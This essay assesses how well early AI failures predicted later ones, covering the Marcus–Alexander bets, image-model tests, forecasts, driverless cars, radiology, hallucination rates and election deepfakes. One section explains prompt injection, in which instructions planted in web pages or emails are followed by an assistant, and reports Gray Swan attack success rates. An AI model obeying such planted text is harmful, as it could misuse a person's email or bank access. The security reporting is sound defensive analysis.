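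Davis and Marcus replied that his test was biased because he had retested only the prompts that GPT-3 got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not decline. They reran their whole set, and *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports that the success rate rose from 45% in 2020 to 50% in 2022. Bizarre answers had become much rarer, but some previously right answers were now wrong. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log if two of six leave and three more join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but incorrectly answered five in 2022.

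The objection is serious. Suppose a model answers each question correctly half the time, at random, and never improves. If someone retests six questions it got wrong, it will get three right on average, which looks like progress from zero. About a third of the time, it will get at least four right. Alexander's 4.5 out of six is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3 had improved, and the rerun of the whole set is much better evidence that it had improved slightly. Neither percentage measures everyday ability, though, because Marcus and Davis had designed the prompts to be hard and had dropped those that an earlier product based on GPT-3 handled sensibly.

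The next model did much better. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 of Alexander's retested prompts correctly. Several commenters suspected that OpenAI's training data now included Marcus's questions, which had become well known. One commenter had reworded a couple of the questions, and GPT-4 did just as well. Another pointed out that web pages about the mistakes mostly quote the wrong answers, which would be unlikely to teach a model the right ones. Both replies are reasonable, but a couple of reworded questions is a tiny sample, and outsiders couldn't check the training data.

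### What Marcus and Alexander disagreed about

Alexander described the history as a cycle. A company releases an impressive model, and a critic, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at something trivial and argues that the task requires true intelligence. A year or two later a bigger model can do the task, and the critic finds a slightly harder one that it can't do.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given question right. But he said his claim had always been about kinds of problem, such as physical reasoning or keeping track of objects, and he saw no sign that newer models had a working picture of the world. He offered to bet that within a day of getting GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures of the same kinds. Alexander turned the bet down because he expected them to succeed.

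Alexander and Pinker disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Alexander thinks human understanding is a deep form of pattern-matching, so larger models might gradually acquire it, but he called himself close to 50-50 on the theory. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 someone would produce a language model that makes few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning. Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, doubted that each new GPT would avoid the last one's blunders. He added that even if it did, that wouldn't show that GPT models were approaching general intelligence.

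Another of Alexander's arguments matters more for someone worried about AI. He wrote that even if these models do something quite unlike human thought, it may still be powerful and dangerous. People can lose money to a scam email even if the model that wrote it didn't understand it.

### The bet on images

Alexander's *My Bet* also concerned DALL-E 2, an image model OpenAI had just released. It was bad at compositionality, which means combining parts correctly into a whole. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it, he got the right shapes and colours in the wrong arrangement. He predicted a slightly better model would solve most such problems. A commenter called Vitor thought truly solving them would be as hard as building human-level AI, and the two agreed to bet $100.

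On 1 June 2025, they would give five prompts to the best image model they could access and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. The table shows the results that counted. The middle two came from outside graders.

| Scene | June 2022 (DALL-E 2) | September 2022 (Imagen) | January 2024 (DALL-E 3) | June 2025 (GPT-4o) |
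|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder, a key in the raven's mouth | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: a child crosses a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | No | No | No | Yes |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox that is wearing lipstick | No | No | No | Yes |
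| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 0/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 5/5 |

In September 2022, three months into the bet, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He scored Google's Imagen three out of five, counting the cat, the llama and the basketball as successes. Imagen would not draw people, so he asked for robots instead and accepted a robot in a little hat as an attempt at a farmer.

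Alexander's readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had its staff grade the pictures. They accepted only the cat. None of the llamas had a bell on its tail, most of the basketballs weren't red, and nobody could recognise the robot as a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim. He had money and pride at stake, and he had scored the pictures two points higher than the graders did.

Surge AI tested newer models in January 2024 and had five people rate each image. Midjourney failed all 50 attempts. DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly in nine of ten images and the farmer in two, but failed the other three prompts every time. Two of its fox pictures came close, so Surge AI asked colleagues who hadn't seen the prompt to describe them. One described a fox floating in front of the astronaut, and others saw a cherry or a tongue where the lipstick should have been. Users on a prediction market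 had given Alexander a 62% chance of winning by the end of 2023, and some of them were furious with the graders.

In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander reports that GPT-4o finally got all five images right in June 2025, each on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

The rule rewarded ability more than reliability, since DALL-E 3 earned the farmer point even though eight of its ten pictures were bad. That standard is right for some purposes, such as faking a photograph, where someone can throw away nine failures and post the tenth. It is wrong for driverless cars, which must work reliably.

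Alexander also reported that GPT-4o couldn't quite produce a picture of a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. He suspected that the model could keep track of only so many details, much like a person who hears a long instruction once. He expected future models to overcome this by drawing one part at a time and checking it against the prompt.

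### Marcus's reply

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that this meant AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so a company's training data could easily include them, and its contractors could produce extra examples of anything known to cause trouble. Alexander hadn't addressed this possibility, although he had guarded against it in his 2022 retest.

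Marcus's second objection, which holds even if nobody cheated, was that five successes can't show that a model handles parts and wholes in general. So he gave GPT-4o a new prompt, asking for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. It failed four times in a row. In one attempt, the person had both arms and the bear had only two heads. He found half a dozen such failures in under an hour.

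Memorised prompts probably don't explain all the progress, though. Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and he called it markedly better than DALL-E 2. His co-author Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, gave GPT-4o 17 prompts that he had earlier tried on ChatGPT. Each time, he allowed three attempts and explained what was wrong after a bad one. ChatGPT had failed 11 of the 17 in November 2024, and GPT-4o failed four in July 2025.

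GPT-4o could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge, but it still gave an aeroplane both eagle's wings and ordinary ones. It also failed the one new prompt Davis tried, for a bicycle with both pedals visible and properly aligned. Three of its five failures involved bicycles, and in one of them the chain didn't form a loop. That fits Marcus's view that the models are better at reproducing how things look than how they work. Davis had put most of these prompts online before, so his results can't rule out the training-data explanation, and one new prompt isn't enough to test it.

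Marcus also mentioned poor scores on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Some puzzles require several rules at once, which is a form of compositionality. The scores were indeed poor when Marcus wrote in July 2025, with the best models below 10%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%, so the scores no longer support his argument. ARC Prize verified that result. It keeps the test puzzles secret, so the model can't simply have memorised them, though companies can train on thousands of similar puzzles.

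He ended by predicting that simple counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in language models. That date is about a year away.

### What image models could do in 2026

Marcus's favourite test dates from 2022, when he noticed that image models could draw an astronaut on a horse but not a horse on an astronaut. His *Image generation* reports that Google's Imagen 4 failed the test all four times he tried it in June 2025.

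OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0*, 2026). Four days later, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shared a picture it had made for another user, who had asked for a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. The picture showed all four in the right order. It also included a road sign the user had not asked for, which read "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS".

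By 2026, the horse and the astronaut were so well known that a model's training data might have included many drawings of them, but this is a weaker explanation for the rest of the stack. It is still only one picture, and people tend to share the ones that turn out well.

Other prompts went less well. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Will Keleher describes asking every new image model for a spider with its left front leg missing. ChatGPT Images 2.0 was the first to remove a leg, but it removed the wrong one. When he tried to correct it, he got a spider with five legs.

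Labels in AI-generated images have improved but still contain errors. In 2025, Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* called GPT-5's labels "reliably and absurdly bad". In 2026, Marcus examined a labelled bicycle from a newer ChatGPT system in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*. He found it impressive at first sight, but one label identified the big rear gear as a brake and another pointed at empty space. When he asked for an unusually tall tandem with a rack and panniers, the gear mechanism was stuck in the back wheel and the rear handlebar was shaped like a saddle. Marcus conceded that the average person couldn't draw it either.

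Marcus's examples have become harder, but some simple ones still expose mistakes that a child can see, such as a spider missing the wrong leg. On the evidence so far, his prediction for 2027 looks likely to come true, and it could even if image models keep improving quickly.

### How much one failure shows

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a failure should change someone's mind. Suppose a model fails at some task, and the cause is either a weakness that developers will soon fix or one that will last. Before seeing the failure, an observer thinks the two equally likely. A lasting weakness makes the model fail for certain. But a fixable one would almost always make today's model fail too, say with a chance of 0.95, because nobody has fixed it yet. The probability that the weakness is a lasting one is then

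(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

The failure raises the observer's estimate only from 50% to 51%. It is good evidence that the model has a weakness now but almost no evidence about how long the weakness will last, because the failure is nearly as likely under one explanation as the other.

Repeated failure means more. If three successive models fail, and a fixable weakness would have survived that long with a chance of only 0.2, the sum becomes

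(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

The starting estimate also matters. Someone who first put the chance of a lasting weakness at 20% would raise it to only 56% after the same three failures.

These inputs are only illustrative, and the image bet shows how easily they can be wrong. Models failed the raven, llama and fox prompts in June 2022, September 2022 and January 2024. After the third failure, the second calculation would have given an 83% chance that the weakness was permanent, but GPT-4o drew all three scenes seventeen months later. An estimate of 83% should be wrong about one time in six, so this doesn't refute the method. But the three tests covered only nineteen months, and the first two models came out within weeks of each other, so the 0.2 input was probably too low. Surge AI knew about all three failures and still said it was confident that someone would win the bet by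 2025.

The same arithmetic limits what Marcus can show with new counterexamples. A critic who can try prompts until one fails will nearly always find a failure, whether or not developers are steadily fixing the weakness. Such a failure is therefore about as uninformative as the first failure in the example. Testing each new model on the same unpublished prompts and counting every result would give better evidence. If the failure rate stayed the same, Marcus's case would be strong. Davis came close to such a test with his 17 prompts, and the number of failures fell by more than half in eight months.

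A reported failure may also come from a model that is already out of date. The economist Gary Smith described how OpenAI's o1 responded to a new form of chess in which bishops and knights swap places and moves. Only the names of the pieces change, but o1 discussed it at length as a challenging new game. *Retroactively Validated Hype* (Gelman, 2026) repeated the story, and a reader then reported that the newer GPT-5.2 had identified the trick immediately. Another reader found that Gemini 3 failed in its fast setting but identified its mistake in the slower one. The newer models may have found Smith's example online.

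### Forecasts that were too low

Stories about individual failures can't show whether people generally underestimate AI. Forecasts are better evidence because people write them down before the result is known, and they count whichever way they turn out.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) what AI would achieve by 2025. In 2025, the institute compared their answers with what had happened. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the result that AI reached.

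| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups had expected slower progress on all four. The specialists did better, but they also gave less than a one-in-ten chance to the Olympiad result, which systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved in July 2025. The superforecasters' usual skill didn't help them much, perhaps because it relies on how often similar things have happened before, and the speed of AI's progress after 2022 had no good precedent.

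The four results provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they all depend on language and reasoning. A single surprise, such as the arrival of reasoning models, could have made every forecast too low. The results are also test scores, so they are relevant only to the first of the five tests.

### Which failures people remember

GPT-2's cookies and the llama's bell are famous partly because later models got them right. A fixed failure makes a good story because a confident critic was proved wrong on a particular date. People have no particular occasion to write about a failure that continues, and they may stop checking for it. Examples collected from memory will therefore include too many failures that were later fixed.

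This is less of a problem for the image bet than for most examples, because Alexander and Vitor agreed on the prompts and the rule in advance, and Alexander had promised to publish the result even if he lost. But he chose a subject on which he expected quick progress. Bets on when cars would drive themselves everywhere or hospitals would stop needing radiologists would have given a different impression, because some failures in those fields lasted for years and many forecasts were much too optimistic.

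## Early failures that lasted: driverless cars, radiology and unreliable answers

In October 2015, Elon Musk said Tesla would have a fully autonomous car in about three years. The following January, he said that within two years owners would be able to summon their cars from across the United States. In April 2019, he promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road the next year. None of this happened on time. Google was overconfident too. Marcus (2025) recalls in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to* that one of its leaders had promised driverless cars everywhere by 2017.

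On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions, with dates attached, about cars, robots and space travel, and he has scored them every New Year since. Many readers thought he was very pessimistic at the time. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that overall he was a little too optimistic. He argues that research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment move at different speeds, and that people make mistakes when they assume the speeds are the same.

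### Driverless cars in 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, and it now operates in 15 markets. Tesla started its own service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. It now runs cars without a monitor in Texas and Florida, but still uses supervisors in the San Francisco Bay Area.

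The technology therefore works, but it arrived years late and works only in certain places. Musk had promised a car that could drive itself anywhere in all conditions, and no car on sale can do that.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By the company's figures, they had about three crashes causing death or serious injury, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. The gap was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, perhaps partly because the figures include crashes that weren't Waymo's fault, such as when a person drives into the back of a stopped Waymo.

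Waymo chose that comparison itself, but an outside estimate also found a lower crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The difference was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can work out a crash rate for them.

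Neither comparison can show reliably how often Waymo cars kill people. US drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's entire record would include about three deaths, and chance could easily double or halve a number that small.

Both comparisons also rely mainly on city streets, and Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an imminent hazard. Three of them had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because of problems with construction zones. The department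 noted that the November incidents happened after those corrections.

Waymo said the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the company has suspended freeway rides in other states as well but still serves California's surface streets. The newspaper's analysis of federal data shows that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. A driverless car can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still repeatedly fail at a task most learner drivers would manage.

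Waymo's cars also need more human help than they appear to. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many of them stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the junctions. Waymo said that its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check, and that thousands of dark signals had created a backlog of requests. Brooks infers that employees look at the camera images and tell the car what to do. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 to fix small problems, such as a door a passenger left open.

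This help costs money, and so do empty journeys. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, its busiest month there, but it now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business makes a profit. General Motors closed its competing service, Cruise, in December 2024, about a year after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the road.

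### Radiology

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, the economist Gary Smith published an article about AI's failure to transform radiology, one of several debunking pieces listed in *Retroactively Validated Hype*.

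Radiologists are still in demand. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Radiologists' average pay had reached $520,000, up 48% since 2015.

Hospitals do use AI. By 2025, US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI radiology tools for tasks such as moving urgent scans up the queue, measuring tumours and sharpening images. Nearly all leave the diagnosis to a doctor. One study that Mousa cites found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest included talking to patients and colleagues, supervising scans and teaching.

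Good performance on a set of test images doesn't mean a hospital can do without radiologists. An AI tool may do worse on images from another hospital's scanner or on a rare disease, and someone has to be responsible for its mistakes. Faster reading can also increase radiologists' workload, because doctors order more scans when results come back quickly.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may prove right about the direction, but a student who followed his advice in 2016 would have given up a secure and very well-paid career.

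### Invented facts

At Christmas 2022, Marcus made seven predictions about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. One was that it would still produce fluent "hallucinations", the researchers' term for facts that a model has made up. Three years later, he accepted that GPT-5 was more impressive than the first ChatGPT but argued that every model since ChatGPT's launch had shared the same core problems.

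Marcus was right that the problem would persist, but his essay gives no error rates, and a prediction that mistakes will still be "common" is hard to prove wrong. Another of his seven predictions has held up less well. He doubted that anyone could reliably connect GPT-4's output to other programs, but software agents now depend on such connections. He maintains that newer models still don't use outside tools reliably.

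OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compares the error rates of two small models, released four months apart, on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that each have one correct answer. OpenAI had selected the questions because they were hard for earlier models.

| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini (April 2025) | GPT-5-thinking-mini (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
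| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model gave no more right answers than the older one, but it made about a third as many errors because it often declined to answer when it was uncertain. OpenAI blames wrong guesses on the way developers score models. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses none, a model scores best by always guessing, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the older model first.

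That part of the problem looks fixable, but the newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it did answer. The questions are deliberately hard, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a chatbot misleads someone who asks an ordinary question.

In an October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity had given to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common fault, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or out-of-date information. The assistants could search the web, so access to the facts doesn't by itself prevent mistakes.

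Researchers have kept working on the problem. In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) identified 14,648 papers from 2022 to early 2025 that discuss the limitations of language models. Reasoning was the most studied limitation, followed by generalisation (coping with unfamiliar cases), hallucination, bias and security. Among preprints, the share of work on hallucination and security grew over the period. These figures measure how much attention a weakness gets rather than how often it causes an error, but the amount of research suggests that developers had not yet fixed these weaknesses.

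### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its user's request in the same stream of text as anything else it reads, such as a web page or an email. Someone who controls the page can plant instructions there, and the model may follow them as if they had come from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The risk is small if the assistant can only write summaries, but an assistant with access to a person's email and bank account could do serious damage.

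When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test in which the security company Gray Swan used only strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, about 34% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. The competing models in Anthropic's comparison did worse.

A 4.7% failure rate, which would be good on most tests, is a serious weakness here because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved, and compared it with online scams. Developers can make attacks rarer and limit what an assistant may do without asking, but attackers will look for ways around each new defence.

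### Why reliability takes so long

A driverless taxi service is judged on all its trips, not just its best attempt, as a model in the image bet was. When a rare error can do serious harm, developers have to handle unusual situations as well as typical ones, and new ones keep arising, such as a flooded street, a city without working traffic lights, or a lane that has closed since yesterday.

Attackers make this harder because they deliberately look for the unusual cases. A car that misreads one road sign in a million is quite safe until someone finds out which sign it is. Law and liability can also keep a person in the job after the software has become good at it. A hospital needs a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis, and a state can ban a whole fleet of driverless cars over a few incidents.

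The risk of failure also grows with the length of a task. If an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly is about 37% (0.99^100).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent can therefore perform very well in a short demonstration and still be useless for a week's work. The table also shows that raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%, a change barely visible in a demonstration, makes an agent likely to complete a 100-step task that it would probably have failed before.

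The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that nobody corrects a mistake. Real agents can run a test, see an error and try again. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of those mistakes does as well as one that gets 99.9% of steps right. Self-correction works best in programming, where a failed test reveals the error, and worst where mistakes go unnoticed or can't be undone.

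### The gap between sometimes and reliably

METR, a US research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this gap with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR gives models many tasks, records which they complete, and fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer.

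When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it estimated that the model would succeed 50% of the time on tasks that take people about 4 hours 49 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take them 27 minutes. Newer models can do much longer tasks, so these figures are more useful for showing the gap between the two task lengths than for judging current ability.

Accumulated slips can't explain all of that gap. If the model had made fatal mistakes at a steady rate, its 80% horizon would have been about a third of its 50% horizon, or roughly an hour and a half. The actual figure was less than a third of that. The model must have failed some fairly short tasks for other reasons, perhaps because it lacked a skill they required. An employer who gave it only half-hour jobs would still have had to check its work, because it would have failed one in five.

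METR warned that the estimate was very uncertain. The 95% range for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than twenty, and METR said it had too few long tasks to set a reliable upper limit. Most of the tasks involved software and had results that a computer could score, unlike much office work. A horizon of nearly five hours also doesn't mean that the model can do half of all tasks that take a person five hours, because people at work have context the model lacks, such as knowledge of their colleagues and memory of the previous month.

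### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasters in 2022 badly underestimated how well AI would do on mathematics and exam questions, but forecasts about what it would do in the world have often been overestimates. Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Marcus recalls predictions that language models would make workers ten times as productive, but the more favourable studies available in late 2025 showed gains of around 30%.

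A more careful example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research in 2027, and one of the two endings is human extinction. In early 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the things it could measure was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario.

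That is a much smaller miss than Musk's. If the ratio held, events that the scenario placed 30 months ahead would happen after about 46. Musk's two-year promise from January 2016 is still unfulfilled after nearly eleven years. A delay that short would give little comfort to someone who fears what *AI 2027* describes, though it would give governments more time to prepare. The grading also covers only the early part of the scenario, which was the easiest to predict.

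*Retroactively Validated Hype* describes a pattern in which a company makes a false claim about what its AI can do, and the claim becomes true a year later. The blog post contrasts this with frauds such as the blood-testing company Theranos, whose product never worked. Driverless cars have followed the same pattern, but with a delay of about a decade.

### Which early failures deserve weight

As in the Bayes example, a failure deserves weight when it persists through several generations of models, especially if developers have tried hard to fix it. Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones again after a recall meant to fix the problem. AI models still invent facts and remain vulnerable to prompt injection after many releases by several companies, all of which would benefit from fixing these problems.

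Evidence that AI does a task unreliably also deserves more weight than evidence that it can't do the task at all. One good picture disproves the claim that a model can't draw a llama with a bell on its tail, but it took tens of millions of miles of driving to make a decent case that a driverless car is safe. Claims that AI can't do something at all will therefore probably be disproved sooner than claims that it can't yet do it reliably.

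These lasting failures are a good reason to doubt that a company will soon replace a whole department with unsupervised agents, or that a long and delicate plan will work the first time. They give us little reason to dismiss fears about fraud or hacking, because an attacker can often fail many times and lose little. By the same calculation as earlier, an attack that fails 99% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Victims or the police may notice the failures and stop the attacker first, but a scammer who sends a million emails can succeed even if almost all of them fail.

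Unreliability is also dangerous in itself. In 2022 Marcus predicted that fluent hallucinations would make it easier to spread plausible falsehoods. A system that is usually right can also be harder to supervise than one that is often wrong, because people stop checking it. IIHS describes this problem in partially automated cars, whose drivers must stay alert and ready to take over. Watching the road while the car drives is monotonous, so attention drifts, and many drivers trust the system too much.

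## Faked content: elections, persuasion and sexual images

A propagandist, like a scammer, can throw away bad attempts and use the good ones. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the full version because people might misuse it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses, including misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam. It also reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that users usually needed a few tries to get a good sample. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its samples were reasonable.

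### The text generator that OpenAI held back

Many researchers and journalists found the warning ridiculous. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* called GPT-2 neither sexy nor scary. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* reported that some critics suspected OpenAI of trying to create hype by exaggerating the model's power. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton mocked the "puffy press release" and the newspapers that fell for it.

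Lipton's serious objection was that GPT-2 was ordinary science. He thought dozens of laboratories could do the same within a month or two, so OpenAI would achieve nothing by keeping its model private. But he agreed that realistic machine-written text posed some risk to society. In 2015 he had trained a neural network to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that another organisation could build GPT-2 for about $100,000. That price would stop a small group but not a foreign government, which he considered most likely to abuse it. He was sure that people would use such models maliciously, but he didn't know whether OpenAI should release GPT-2.

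OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Researchers at Cornell University found that people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and gave 6.07 to text from a version less than a quarter of the size. A centre that studies extremism showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

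OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of GPT-2's text, and warned that this was too inaccurate to use alone. Suppose, for example, that a website receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and its detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the human posts. It will flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flags will be wrong.

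In 2019, OpenAI warned that people could use GPT-2 to produce misleading news articles. Nine months passed without recorded misuse, but OpenAI cautioned that it couldn't see every threat and that misuse would become more likely as models wrote more reliably. In October 2026, the company reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that some legitimate outlets published them. Critics of the 2019 warning were mostly right about GPT-2, but people did misuse later models.

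### The elections of 2024

Before the 2024 US presidential election, 82% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that people would use AI to spread fake information about the candidates, according to a Pew study cited in Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Experts warn of political campaigns made fake by AI* (2026). The World Economic Forum had called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk.

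Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* tested that fear against every example that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world in 2024. The researchers identified what AI had done in each and estimated what similar content would have cost without it. Half of the uses weren't deceptive. Schneier reports in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* that the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. The researchers concluded that the demand for misinformation mattered more than the supply.

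That leaves about 39 deceptive cases worldwide. The real number was certainly higher, because journalists could count only fakes that someone had noticed, but a fake probably has to reach many people to change a national election. Fakes cost little to make by hand, which is good evidence that AI added little to any single one. It is weaker evidence that AI didn't increase their number, because a forger who can make one picture cheaply may not have time to make a thousand.

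The best-known American case was a phone message in a cloned version of President Biden's voice that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. A New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. A human mimic could have recorded the same message. The political consultant who hired the magician faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

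Falsehoods that didn't depend on AI were far more successful. PolitiFact reports that AI didn't drive the invented story about immigrants eating pets or the false claims about hurricane relief, two of the main falsehoods in the weeks before the vote. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the 2023 and 2024 elections, concludes that other factors, such as politicians' willingness to lie, largely outweighed AI's influence.

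### The 2026 midterms

AI-made political advertising was widespread by the campaign for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks US political advertising, published several counts during the campaign. It estimated that sponsors had spent only about $50,000 on such advertisements in 2024.

| Count | Advertisements found | Spending |
|---|---|---|
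| May | 33 | $19.7 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October | 220 | More than $137 million |
| Last weekend before the vote | Close to 300 | More than $187 million |

The last count comes from CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, and the October count from NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026).

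On these figures, spending rose more than 3,700-fold in two years. Most of the money paid for showing the advertisements, and the totals include advertisements that used AI only to touch up one photograph as well as those that faked a whole scene. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that staff found the advertisements through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own viewing. Journalists were looking harder in 2026 than in 2024, which may have inflated the increase. But the project calls its totals an undercount, since many uses of AI leave no visible trace and no federal rule requires a disclaimer. Of the advertisements it had found by September, 69% had no disclaimer.

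Known AI advertising was also a small part of the campaign, at least early on. In late May, spending on it stood at $19.7 million, equal to about 1% of the almost $2 billion spent on congressional and governors' races, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026).

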